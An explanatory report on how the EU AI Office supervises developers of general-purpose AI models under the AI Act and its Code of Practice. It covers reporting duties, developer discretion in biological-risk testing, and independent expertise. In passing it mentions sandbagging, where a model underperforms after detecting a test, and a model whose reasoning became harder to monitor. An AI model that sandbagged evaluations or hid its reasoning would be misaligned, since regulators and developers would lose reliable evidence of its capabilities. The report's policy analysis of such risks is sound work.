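# Independent expertise and developer evidence in EU regulation of general-purpose AI

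## What does EU law ask of developers of general-purpose AI, and what must the regulator find out?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished products with a particular use. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as one high-risk example. A separate chapter covers the general-purpose models that many of these products run on. The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies that develop these models, and its AI Office does the daily work. The Office has to judge whether a company has tested its model properly and dealt with the dangers it found. The company holds most of the evidence on both points.

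### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar example. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. This applies even if the company offers the model for free, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes, or is based outside the EU, according to Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Businesses that fine-tune another company's model become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

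Developers have heavier duties for models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The legal definition is narrower. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model.

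Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider must then notify the Commission, but may argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk.

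The proxy may become less useful over time. Independent experts led the drafting of the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that spells out the Act's duties. In July 2025 they published a statement that now heads the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add criteria other than computing power, or set up a quick way to contest the presumption. If the estimates are right and the threshold doesn't change, the Office will have far more companies to check than the drafters expected.

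### What Articles 53 and 55 require

The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, applies to every provider. A provider must keep technical documentation of its model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation or provide the information for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk.

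Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the machines that hold it against cyberattack.

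Neither article fixes how many tests are enough, or who should run them.

### The Code of Practice

The Code exists to fill that gap. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, model providers among them. It has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security is for the few whose models pose systemic risk. The last of these holds ten of the Code's twelve commitments:

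1. Safety and Security Framework: write, apply and update a standing document on how the company assesses and limits systemic risk.
2. Risk identification: work out which systemic risks the model could pose, always including four that the Code names.
3. Risk analysis: study each of those risks, among other things by testing the model and monitoring it after release.
4. Risk acceptance: set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead only if the model meets them.
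5. Safety mitigations: install safeguards that hold up when people try to get round them.
6. Security mitigations: protect the model against theft, leaks and unauthorised access.
7. Model Reports: report to the AI Office on the model, its risks and its safeguards.
8. Responsibility: settle who in the company answers for systemic risk, and give those people the means to do it.
9. Serious incidents: track and report them, with first reports due two to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement.
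10. Documentation: keep records for the AI Office, and publish summaries where the risks call for it.

The Code has modest legal weight. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard requested by the Commission) is published. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies with the requirements the standard covers, but following the Code creates no such "presumption of conformity". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, confirms this in recital 41, which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect".

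On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, found the Code adequate as a tool for demonstrating compliance, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records. A company that signs the Code makes the ten promises (or, for most providers, the two in the other chapters), but neither its signature nor the official approval of the Code shows that it keeps them.

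Signing the Code changes how the Office assesses a company. The Commission has promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Under its guidelines, summarised in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), it will focus enforcement against signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. That is a more definite question than Article 55 gives the Office, but it makes enforcement depend almost entirely on evidence of adherence.

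A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as a signatory. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess, and the Commission expects it to send the AI Office a report on how it intends to comply. The Office will probably find such reports harder to judge, since it has no agreed list of measures to compare them with.

### Who supervises, and since when

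Five bodies have a part in this.

- The European Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it takes the formal decisions.
- The AI Office is the part of the Commission that does this work. It has no separate legal existence: wherever the Act mentions the Office, it means the Commission.
- The AI Board brings together one representative from each member state and advises the Commission, including on whether the Code is adequate.
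- The Advisory Forum gives the Commission and the Board the views of industry, start-ups, civil society and academia.
- The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and can warn it about risky models.

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, did not begin until 2 August 2026. During that first year, the Commission expected providers to "informally collaborate" with the Office's technical staff, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The evidence on these older models may never be complete. Orrick explains that their providers need not retrain a model, or make it unlearn material, where that is not feasible, but they must disclose and justify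 any gaps in their information.

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these dates, although it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The text in the EU's Official Journal does not amend Articles 53 and 55, or Article 51, which contains the systemic-risk threshold. Three of its changes do matter here. The Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure; it assesses whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. The Office also gained wider responsibility, with powers of inspection, for many AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. Finally, a new paragraph entitles the Office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, but gives no figure. In 2025, the chairs of the safety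 chapter had asked for 100 staff in the AI Safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act.

### What the Office must find out: the case of biological risk

Commitment 3 requires every signatory to analyse, among other risks, whether its model could help someone carry out a biological attack, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The signatory must test for this with evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". If a company reports that it did so and that its model offers no meaningful help, the Office cannot tell from that conclusion alone whether the model is harmless in this respect or the tests were too weak to find the danger.

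The regulator first needs to know which tests the company ran. The Code's examples range from sets of questions and answers to human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model. A model's score on virology exam questions is evidence of what information it can provide, but an uplift study is much better evidence of whether a novice would get further with its help. A company that had run either test could truthfully write that it had evaluated its model for biological risk.

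Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. A model usually exists in several versions, and the one on sale has training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. Developers may also keep a "helpful-only" version with few of these safeguards. The public version may score low because it refuses to answer, even though it still has the dangerous knowledge and a determined user might get round the refusals. Results from an early version are also weak evidence about a later one with more training or better tools.

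An evaluation team with only two days and standard prompts could make a capable model look safe without reporting anything false. Elicitation is the technical work of getting a model to perform at its best, by giving it more computing time, better tools, tailored prompts or further training. Signatories' elicitation must at least match what a realistic attacker could do, and they must guard against sandbagging, where a model underperforms because it has detected a test. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and it provides for engineers to fix software bugs that would artificially lower the scores.

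Omissions are the hardest thing for the regulator to detect. A company may have run a test and not reported it, or never thought of the test that mattered. The Code also lets a signatory go without independent external evaluators if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. An official can check the tests in a report, but needs either the company's internal records or a good idea of what a competent test programme contains to notice that one is missing.

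That second need would remain even if every company were perfectly candid. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, so the standard moves as the field does. A full and honest file on what a company did cannot show whether better methods were available at the time, so the Office needs expertise from outside the company to judge that.

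### Three kinds of evidence

Developer evidence consists of the technical documentation, Framework, Model Reports and incident reports that a company supplies about itself. It is usually the most detailed evidence available, and it may be the only evidence on unreleased versions or training methods. But the company chooses the tests, reports the results and has a commercial interest in them.

Regulatory evidence is evidence that the Office produces itself or compels a company to provide. The Office can evaluate a model, and it can demand documents and answers under threat of a fine. That threat gives the company a reason not to mislead the Office or withhold information, but the company still writes the answers. When the Office runs its own evaluation, it doesn't depend on the company's account of the results, though it still needs access to the right version of the model and staff who can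 test it well.

Independent evidence comes from people whom the developer does not control, such as academic researchers, the scientific panel and outside evaluators. Research that the Office commissions also counts when outside researchers reach the findings. The Code's test for "independent external" is fairly strict. It requires that they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and are free from its control in reaching conclusions. Such people often lack access. For example, a researcher with only the public product cannot examine the helpful-only version or read the company's discarded results.

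Some evidence does not fit neatly into these categories. An outside evaluator's findings may reach the Office inside the developer's own Model Report. The Code partly addresses this by letting a signatory have its evaluators tell the Office directly what access and resources they had. A whistleblower has inside knowledge of the developer but reports without its approval. The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists one among the Office's new tools, along with a channel for companies that build on a provider's model and suspect the provider of breaking the rules.

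In the biological case the Office would need all of these sources. The developer knows which version it tested and for how long. An independent specialist can judge whether the tests were any good. To learn whether the developer left out an unwelcome result, the Office would have to obtain the underlying records, hear from someone who had seen them, or rerun the tests itself.

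## What do developers tell the AI Office, and how much do they decide themselves?

A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter commits to sending the AI Office a series of documents, from shortly before a model's release until it leaves the market. These documents are the Office's main regular source of information on how the company handles systemic risk. The Code sets most deadlines to the day but lets the company decide much of the substance, including which dangers to plan for, how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

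### What a signatory sends, and when

Developers must first notify the AI Office of a model with systemic risk, under Article 52(1) of the AI Act. The Code adds nothing to what the notification must contain, but the time limit for the Framework runs from the notification date. The timetable below is based on the measures in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter. "Sign-off" means the company's internal approval.

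| Document | Trigger | Deadline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Notification of a model with systemic risk | Sign-off within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release; to the Office within five business days of sign-off | 1.1, 1.4 |
| Framework assessment | Reasonable grounds to doubt the Framework or the company's adherence to it, or 12 months since release | Whichever comes first; any updated Framework goes to the Office within five business days of sign-off | 1.3, 1.4 |
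| Model Report | Release on the EU market | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report | 7.1–7.5, 7.7 |
| Model Report update | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | A "reasonable" time, or before release if the company is changing the model on purpose; to the Office within five business days of sign-off | 7.6, 7.7 |
| Regular update, most capable models only | Six months since the last report | At least every six months, with exceptions | 7.6 |
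| First incident report | A serious incident involving the model | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 9.3 |
| Later incident reports | The incident continues, or the company resolves it | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | 9.3 |
| Detailed records | A request from the Office | None fixed | 10.1 |

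The Framework describes the company's general method. It must state and justify the criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk, and list the safeguards the company would add as its models become more dangerous. It also explains who in the company is responsible and whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on a release. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that crosses a higher risk threshold than any of its models so far, which gives the Office advance warning. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability.

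The Framework assessment could be more revealing, because the company must record each time it has departed from its Framework since the last assessment, and why. But Measure 1.4 requires the company to send the Office only the Framework and its updates. A company could therefore discover that it had broken its own rules, plan a remedy, and not report the finding until the Office asked for it.

A Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model. Under Measure 7.1, the company describes how it built the model, which versions exist and how their safeguards differ. Under Measure 7.2, it must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This is useful to a regulator because it commits the company in advance to what would change its conclusion. Under Measure 7.3, the company reports all evaluation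 results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explains how testers ran and scored each test and how they drew out the model's abilities. It also describes the safeguards and its development plans for the next six months. Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside evaluators. Measure 7.5 adds any technical advance that changes the wider risks, such as a cheaper way to train capable models.

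Developers must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to check the scoring. If a developer had mis-scored one answer in ten, five random samples would contain no errors 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). The AI Office would need about 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. It can ask for more than five, but developers don't have to provide them unless it does.

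Timing is a bigger weakness, because the chapter doesn't require companies to wait for the Office's opinion before releasing a model. A company may also submit the full Model Report three weeks after launch if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Until then, the Office has an interim report with only the items in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. It would therefore receive the company's reasons for releasing the model before the test results they are based on.

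After release, the company itself judges when new facts have "materially undermined" its earlier justification. The Code's examples include new tools for the model, near misses (events that could have become serious incidents but did not) and better test methods. The six-monthly update is a useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on that judgement. But it is not required if the model has not changed, if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month.

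Unlike the other documents, incident reports cover a subject the company does not choose. The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. The root cause analysis may come later and is due in full only with the final report. The deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors poorly will also report late. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that the Commission issued a common form on 4 November 2025. The form should at least make these reports easier to compare.

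The Office has shown a broader interest in what happens after release. At a July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a group set up under the Code, it discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. The company must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods, but it doesn't have to compile this information until the Office asks for it.

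### Where the company decides

A company makes its most consequential choice early, when it writes "appropriate" risk scenarios under Measure 2.2. These are accounts of how a harm might come about, and the company decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. One company might describe a lone novice trying to make a pathogen, and another a small group with laboratory training. The scenario determines how hard the company must test, because elicitation, the effort to draw out what a model can do, has to match the attackers in the scenario (Appendix 3.2). A company that imagines a weaker attacker may therefore put less effort into elicitation.

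Most of the later steps leave the company similar discretion. Measure 3.2 lets it choose its test methods. The Model Report must compare scores with human baselines "where applicable", but the Code does not specify whether those humans should be novices or specialists. Under Measure 3.4, a risk estimate can be as vague as "moderate" or as precise as a probability range multiplied by damage in euros. The Code calls for some open-ended testing on top of its 20-day guideline, but has no rule for deciding when testers have searched enough.

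The company also defines its own risk tiers and explains why they keep the risk acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached, plus a safety margin for error. Companies worked in a similar way before the Code existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, notes that every company policy in its original August 2024 study used capability thresholds, such as the potential to help develop biological weapons. However, two companies that both have a biological threshold may set it at very different levels.

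METR has also shown how much of a Framework developers decide themselves. In August 2025 it published an example Framework for an imaginary developer, drawn mainly from the Code's safety chapter. The example combines sample wording with placeholder sections. A company could quickly copy the structure, but the Office would learn very little until the company completed those sections.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* limits this discretion. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and it requires methods that are at least state of the art, so a bad choice may be a breach. Its objectives also confirm that following the Code does not settle whether a company has complied with the law. Still, the company has an advantage because it chooses first. An official who disagrees with its reasoned decision has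 to explain why a different scenario or threshold was necessary.

### Equal models, different reports

To see how these choices add up, suppose that companies A and B have equally capable models, which would get the same score on the same test run in the same way. Each company tests a helpful-only version of its model for biological risk, uses qualified testers, gives them 25 business days and explains its choices in writing.

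Company A considers a scenario in which a lone novice uses the model through an ordinary subscription. It recruits 200 novices and gives them a harmless laboratory-planning task. Half may use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. In the group with the model, 45 of 100 succeed, compared with 25 of 100 in the other group, a gain of 20 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true gain probably lies between about 7 and 33 points. Company A has set its threshold at 40 points, so it reports that the model is safely below it.

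Company B's scenario involves a small, trained and well-funded group. Its testers give the model search tools and let it attempt each of 200 laboratory questions ten times before it gives a final answer. The model gets 132 right (66%), while human specialists average 60%. Company B's threshold is specialist performance, so it reports that the model has crossed this threshold and that the company has added stronger safeguards.

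The Office now has results that put Company A's model 20 points below its threshold and Company B's six points above. It cannot convert one figure into the other, because Company A measured what people achieved with the model's help, Company B measured the model's own answers, and the two used different comparison groups. The models are equally capable by assumption, so an official would be wrong to conclude that Company B's is more dangerous.

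Company B looks worse partly because it tested its model more rigorously. Suppose its testers had assumed the attacker was a lone novice and allowed one attempt per question with no tools, and the score had fallen to 50%. The same model would have scored below the specialists and under the threshold. A company that noticed this would have a reason to assume a weaker attacker in its next test.

The Office would need results from both models on at least one common test, with the same tools, number of attempts and comparison group. More random samples would not help here, and neither would complete honesty, which both companies have already shown.

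### What GovAI found on biological risk

Companies' evaluations of biological risk are also hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. The report attributes this to the considerable discretion that existing requirements leave to providers.

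It identifies two further gaps. Companies have mostly evaluated their models as ordinary outside customers would use them, and have less consistently considered other settings that can change the risk, such as trusted access programmes, which give selected users capabilities withheld from the public. The Office also has little information about how companies monitor, escalate and respond to worrying biological findings before or after release.

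The report makes nine recommendations, five of them priorities. One is to evaluate the biological risks of trusted access. Measure 7.1 already requires signatories to describe their model versions and the safeguards on each, so the Office should at least know that a less restricted version exists. But that description does not show what would happen if a vetted biologist misused their account or lost control of it.

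Another priority is to set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release, which would address a gap in the Code. If a company sees users getting dangerous help from its model but knows of no resulting harm, the incident deadlines may not apply. The Office would then learn of this promptly only if the company decided its earlier justification no longer held.

GovAI also wants companies to tie each capability threshold to a specific response. Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier. A promise such as "We will strengthen our protections" fits that wording but would be almost impossible to enforce. The Office could more easily check a promise to withhold the model from the public until its filters passed a particular test.

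The remaining two priorities are that companies should report how well their safeguards perform and withstand attack, and that they should report biological uplift in a standard format. The first will be difficult. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. A standard format for uplift would have put Company A's novice and Company B's trained group side by side, so an official would have seen at once why the results differed. The results would still not have been comparable, because the companies had run different tests.

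Some of the nine recommendations need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code. Companies could adopt the others now, and the Office could reasonably ask any company that doesn't to explain why.

### A public list of judgement calls

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that many of the decisions behind a safety claim are judgements about values or acceptable error, but companies present them as technical details. Lena proposes a public taxonomy, owned by the AI Office, of the steps in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable. Each company would enter its decision at each step and the principle behind it. The Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could see which companies were consistent outliers and challenge them.

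Three examples from 2026 illustrate how much developers decide themselves. When OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes, reasoning that a model that refuses a task may well be able to do it. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment (its tendency to act as intended). Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, but committed a few days later to hosting outside evaluators inside the company.

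The proposal works best on the first example. A model that completes 50 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 20 scores 70% under OpenAI's rule and 50% if refusals count as failures. A taxonomy with an entry for refusals would show which rule each company had used, and with the raw counts an official could recalculate one score to match the other. The proposal would help less with Companies A and B. Officials could see from the entries why the two companies' results disagree, but no one can convert the results of a study of novices into a score on exam questions.

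Companies must already give the Office some of this information. Measure 7.3 requires them to describe how they scored their evaluations, which should include how they treated refusals, and Measure 10.1 covers key decisions and the reasons for choosing a method. With the taxonomy, the main change would be that every company answers the same questions in the same order, and in public. Omissions would also be easy to spot because they would appear as blank entries.

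In the second example, how much confidence a company should have before release is a value judgement, but whether a model's alignment is a dependable safeguard is largely a question of evidence. If the whole decision were classified as a value judgement in the taxonomy, a company could defend a weak empirical claim as a matter of principle. The Office would have to separate the two parts at every step, and experts will often disagree about where to divide them.

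In the third example, Anthropic could enter a principle for each of its decisions on outside access, but no form could show the Office whether the principle came before or after the decision. Martino Lena acknowledges that good faith, commercial judgement or outside pressure could each explain what the company did. The taxonomy would be worth adding to the next version of the Code, since most of the material for it already exists, but the Office would still need common tests and internal records.

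### What published policies can prove

Before signatories began to report to the Office, outsiders had to rely on what companies chose to publish. The broadest comparison of company practices with the Code from that period is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, by Stelling, Yang and colleagues, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025. They read public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards (the summaries that companies publish with a new model). For each safety measure in the Code's third draft, they looked for passages describing something similar. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

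That evidence was useful during the drafting, when it mattered whether the Code was asking for anything unheard of, but it is much weaker evidence of what companies do today. The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, and the final chapter has ten. Five companies out of more than a dozen is also a low bar, because most of the others might have published nothing on the same point. Stelling and colleagues state that the study was not meant as a test of compliance.

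A larger problem is that a matching passage proves only that a company wrote it. A company's policy may promise tests before every major release, but it doesn't show how long the testers had or whether managers overrode the result. Model cards are better evidence of what a company did, because they describe tests already done, but the company chooses what to include. The unredacted Model Reports should be more informative and less selective, because they cover specific tests and must include all the relevant results. A company that sends a misleading report also risks losing its regulator's trust.

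OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, is the company's own account of how it complies. OpenAI says it contributed to the Code and endorsed it. It says it has tested its models extensively before release for years, publishes system cards (its version of model cards) with major releases, and has a network of outside experts who help with testing. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how it evaluates and manages serious risks, and a newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit legal requirements such as the Code. OpenAI also cites its work with the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

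All of this may be accurate, and it shows that OpenAI has the processes the Code calls for. But the post contains no test results, thresholds or examples of a release that those processes delayed, so a reader cannot tell how well they work. OpenAI also presents its trusted access programme for cybersecurity as a way to help defenders while reducing misuse. GovAI thinks trusted access programmes in biology need their own risk evaluation.

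### The case for discretion

OpenAI argues in the same post that rules should be pragmatic, proportionate and "must remain flexible enough to adapt" as the technology advances. The company has an obvious interest in that view, but Martino Lena also thinks that fixed safety standards may be the wrong goal, given the pace of change. The Code lists better evaluation methods among the reasons for updating a Model Report. If a regulation had made one biology test compulsory in 2025, every company might now have to run a test that no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

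If companies know exactly which questions the Office will look at in a fixed test, they may also train their models on similar material, deliberately or not, which would make the scores meaningless. Discretion also lets companies develop new methods. Under one of the Code's recitals, a company that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should get credit for advancing the field, but it could hardly do that if it had to follow a single method.

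Developers also know things about their models that officials cannot. Their engineers have watched a model through training and seen where it behaves oddly, and they know which tools it will soon be able to use. A standard test written for every model would miss a weakness that only one of them has.

These are strong reasons to let companies design their own tests, but much weaker reasons to let each company choose its own reporting format, since a common format would not interfere with good engineering. They also do not justify leaving the thresholds entirely to companies. Knowing a model well helps a company estimate how much the model would help an attacker, but it gives the company no special authority on how much of that help the public should accept.

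The Office could keep most of the benefits by asking for a small set of common tests, run under stated conditions, alongside whatever else a company considers informative. The extra burden would be modest for firms that can afford to train such models. The Office would have the harder task, because it would need to follow the research closely enough to know when the common tests were out of date and replace them.

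## How does the AI Office collect independent research on what the Code requires?

The AI Office has drawn on outside experts since 2024, first to write the Code and then to help settle what it means. Their work has reached the Office through the drafting groups, a pool of researchers run by the Commission's research service, a published study of one commitment, and a standing group for the companies that signed the Code. The Office also receives opinions from the scientific panel and buys model tests. This research mostly concerns the standard that companies must meet, so officials still need evidence about a particular company to find out whether it meets that standard.

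### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society groups, rightsholders, academics and other independent experts to take part in drafting the Code. Providers had to show existing or planned business in the EU and civil society groups had to have a presence there, but academics needed only relevant expertise. A public consultation on the same questions drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024.

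Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. The Office chose 13 unpaid chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and most worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and universities in Canada.

The chairs wrote the Code's text themselves and could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, whereas a European standards body has to seek consensus among its members. The Office kept control in other ways. It wrote the consultation questions, gave the chairs legal advice and itself drafted the template for summaries of training content, which, unlike the voluntary Code, is compulsory for every provider.

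| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages of commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments, without performance indicators |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | 12 commitments in three separate chapters |

The chairs worked fast to meet the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 but still finished late. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs had three weeks to read the comments and publish the second. That was enough time to correct mistakes, hear objections and draw on what the experts already knew, but hardly enough to commission a study or run an experiment.

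### What expert evidence changed

The drafts changed a lot, but it is difficult to show that a particular piece of evidence caused a particular change. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described explaining the chairs' reasoning as one of their central priorities. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) attributed "substantial changes" to feedback, but neither statement connects a specific submission to a specific clause. The chairs also signed confidentiality declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the Office agrees.

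The clearest dispute over evidence concerned the list of risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, objected that the list in the first draft favoured catastrophic and national security risks, which it said might lead companies to neglect more concrete harms. It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with existing technology. The chairs evidently disagreed, since the final Code makes every signatory examine both dangers, along with loss of control and harmful manipulation. CDT was right to ask how much a model adds to what people can already do, but its factual claim dates from 2024 and models have become far more capable since.

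Advocates of fundamental rights had more success. Catelijne Muller took part in the drafting as an expert for ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, and argued for stronger protection. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, report that the final text dropped language that had played down fundamental rights, and that companies must now consider these rights when they identify systemic risks. This is the change Muller wanted, but other participants may have asked for it too, so her contribution is a plausible but unproven cause.

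Other changes made the Office's job harder. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), earlier drafts included whistleblower protections, but the final text only refers to the existing EU directive. They think the directive probably would not protect employees in the United States, where several of the largest developers are based. The chairs also removed the second draft's performance indicators. Indicators can turn into box-ticking, but they give officials something definite to check. Without them, the Office has to work out for itself what good performance of each measure looks like.

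The Office could make the next revision easier to follow by publishing a table of the main submissions, with the chairs' answer to each. This would take little work, and it would show whether a well-supported objection was rejected on its merits or because nobody had time to consider it.

### Did industry have too much influence?

Muller and Teilhard De Chardin call the drafting an "industry-dominated process". They argue that the final decisions relied heavily on what companies already did, and they object most to the risk tiers, under which a provider decides which systemic risks are acceptable. Model providers also had better access to the chairs than anyone else. They had their own workshops, while most other participants met the chairs only in four large plenary sessions where few people could speak.

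The first defence of that access is that Article 56 of the Act allows providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". Only providers can sign the Code, which is voluntary and would be useless if none of them signed it. They also know the technology best. The chairs could meet anyone who asked, and the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to further discussions.

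Industry groups mostly found the Code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies, according to *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP also quotes Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament who led work on the Act. He said providers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to keep to the Code.

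Complaints from both sides do not show that the result was balanced. Stelling and colleagues had found considerable overlap between the Code and company policies, but this does not show that companies dictated the Code. A code meant to describe the state of the art would naturally resemble the practice of the more careful companies. Soder and Prović offer another explanation, that the Code builds on principles that governments and companies had already accepted at international summits.

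The complaint about access is much better founded. Companies had more chances to explain what they thought impractical, and nobody outside the process can check how often they were right. Soder and Prović still see independent chairs as a promising alternative to traditional standards bodies, which allow limited public input and may charge fees that smaller groups cannot afford. They also warn of tokenism, which means inviting many people whose views make no difference. Attendance figures cannot rule out tokenism and are weak evidence that the Office heard good criticism.

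### The Joint Research Centre's expert pool

The chairs could not settle every question in the Code. The AI Office added a note to the second draft suggesting that some material on systemic risk might belong in the Commission's guidelines instead. The Office had a separate source of research for those guidelines.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, set up and coordinated a worldwide pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025. It worked closely with the AI Office. The experts' task was to develop practical methods for deciding which models count as general-purpose and which might pose systemic risk. They produced six reports:

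- Training compute: what should the Commission consider when it sets a threshold based on the computing power used in training?
- Generality: how can a regulator distinguish a general-purpose model from a narrower one?
- Modified models: when has someone changed a model's behaviour so much that it should count as a new model?
- High-impact capabilities: how can a regulator identify the capabilities that make a model a candidate for the stricter rules?
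- Safety benchmarks: what can standard sets of test questions contribute to the evaluation of systemic risk?
- Reach: should a model's spread through the market count towards systemic risk?

These approaches need different kinds of evidence. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but measuring a model's capabilities or behaviour requires testing the finished model, and data on its reach exist only once people use it. A regulator that relied on compute alone could act early but might pick out the wrong models. Soder and Prović put the number of models above the systemic-risk threshold at about 33 in July 2025, and saw a notable gap between that figure and the scope the drafters had intended.

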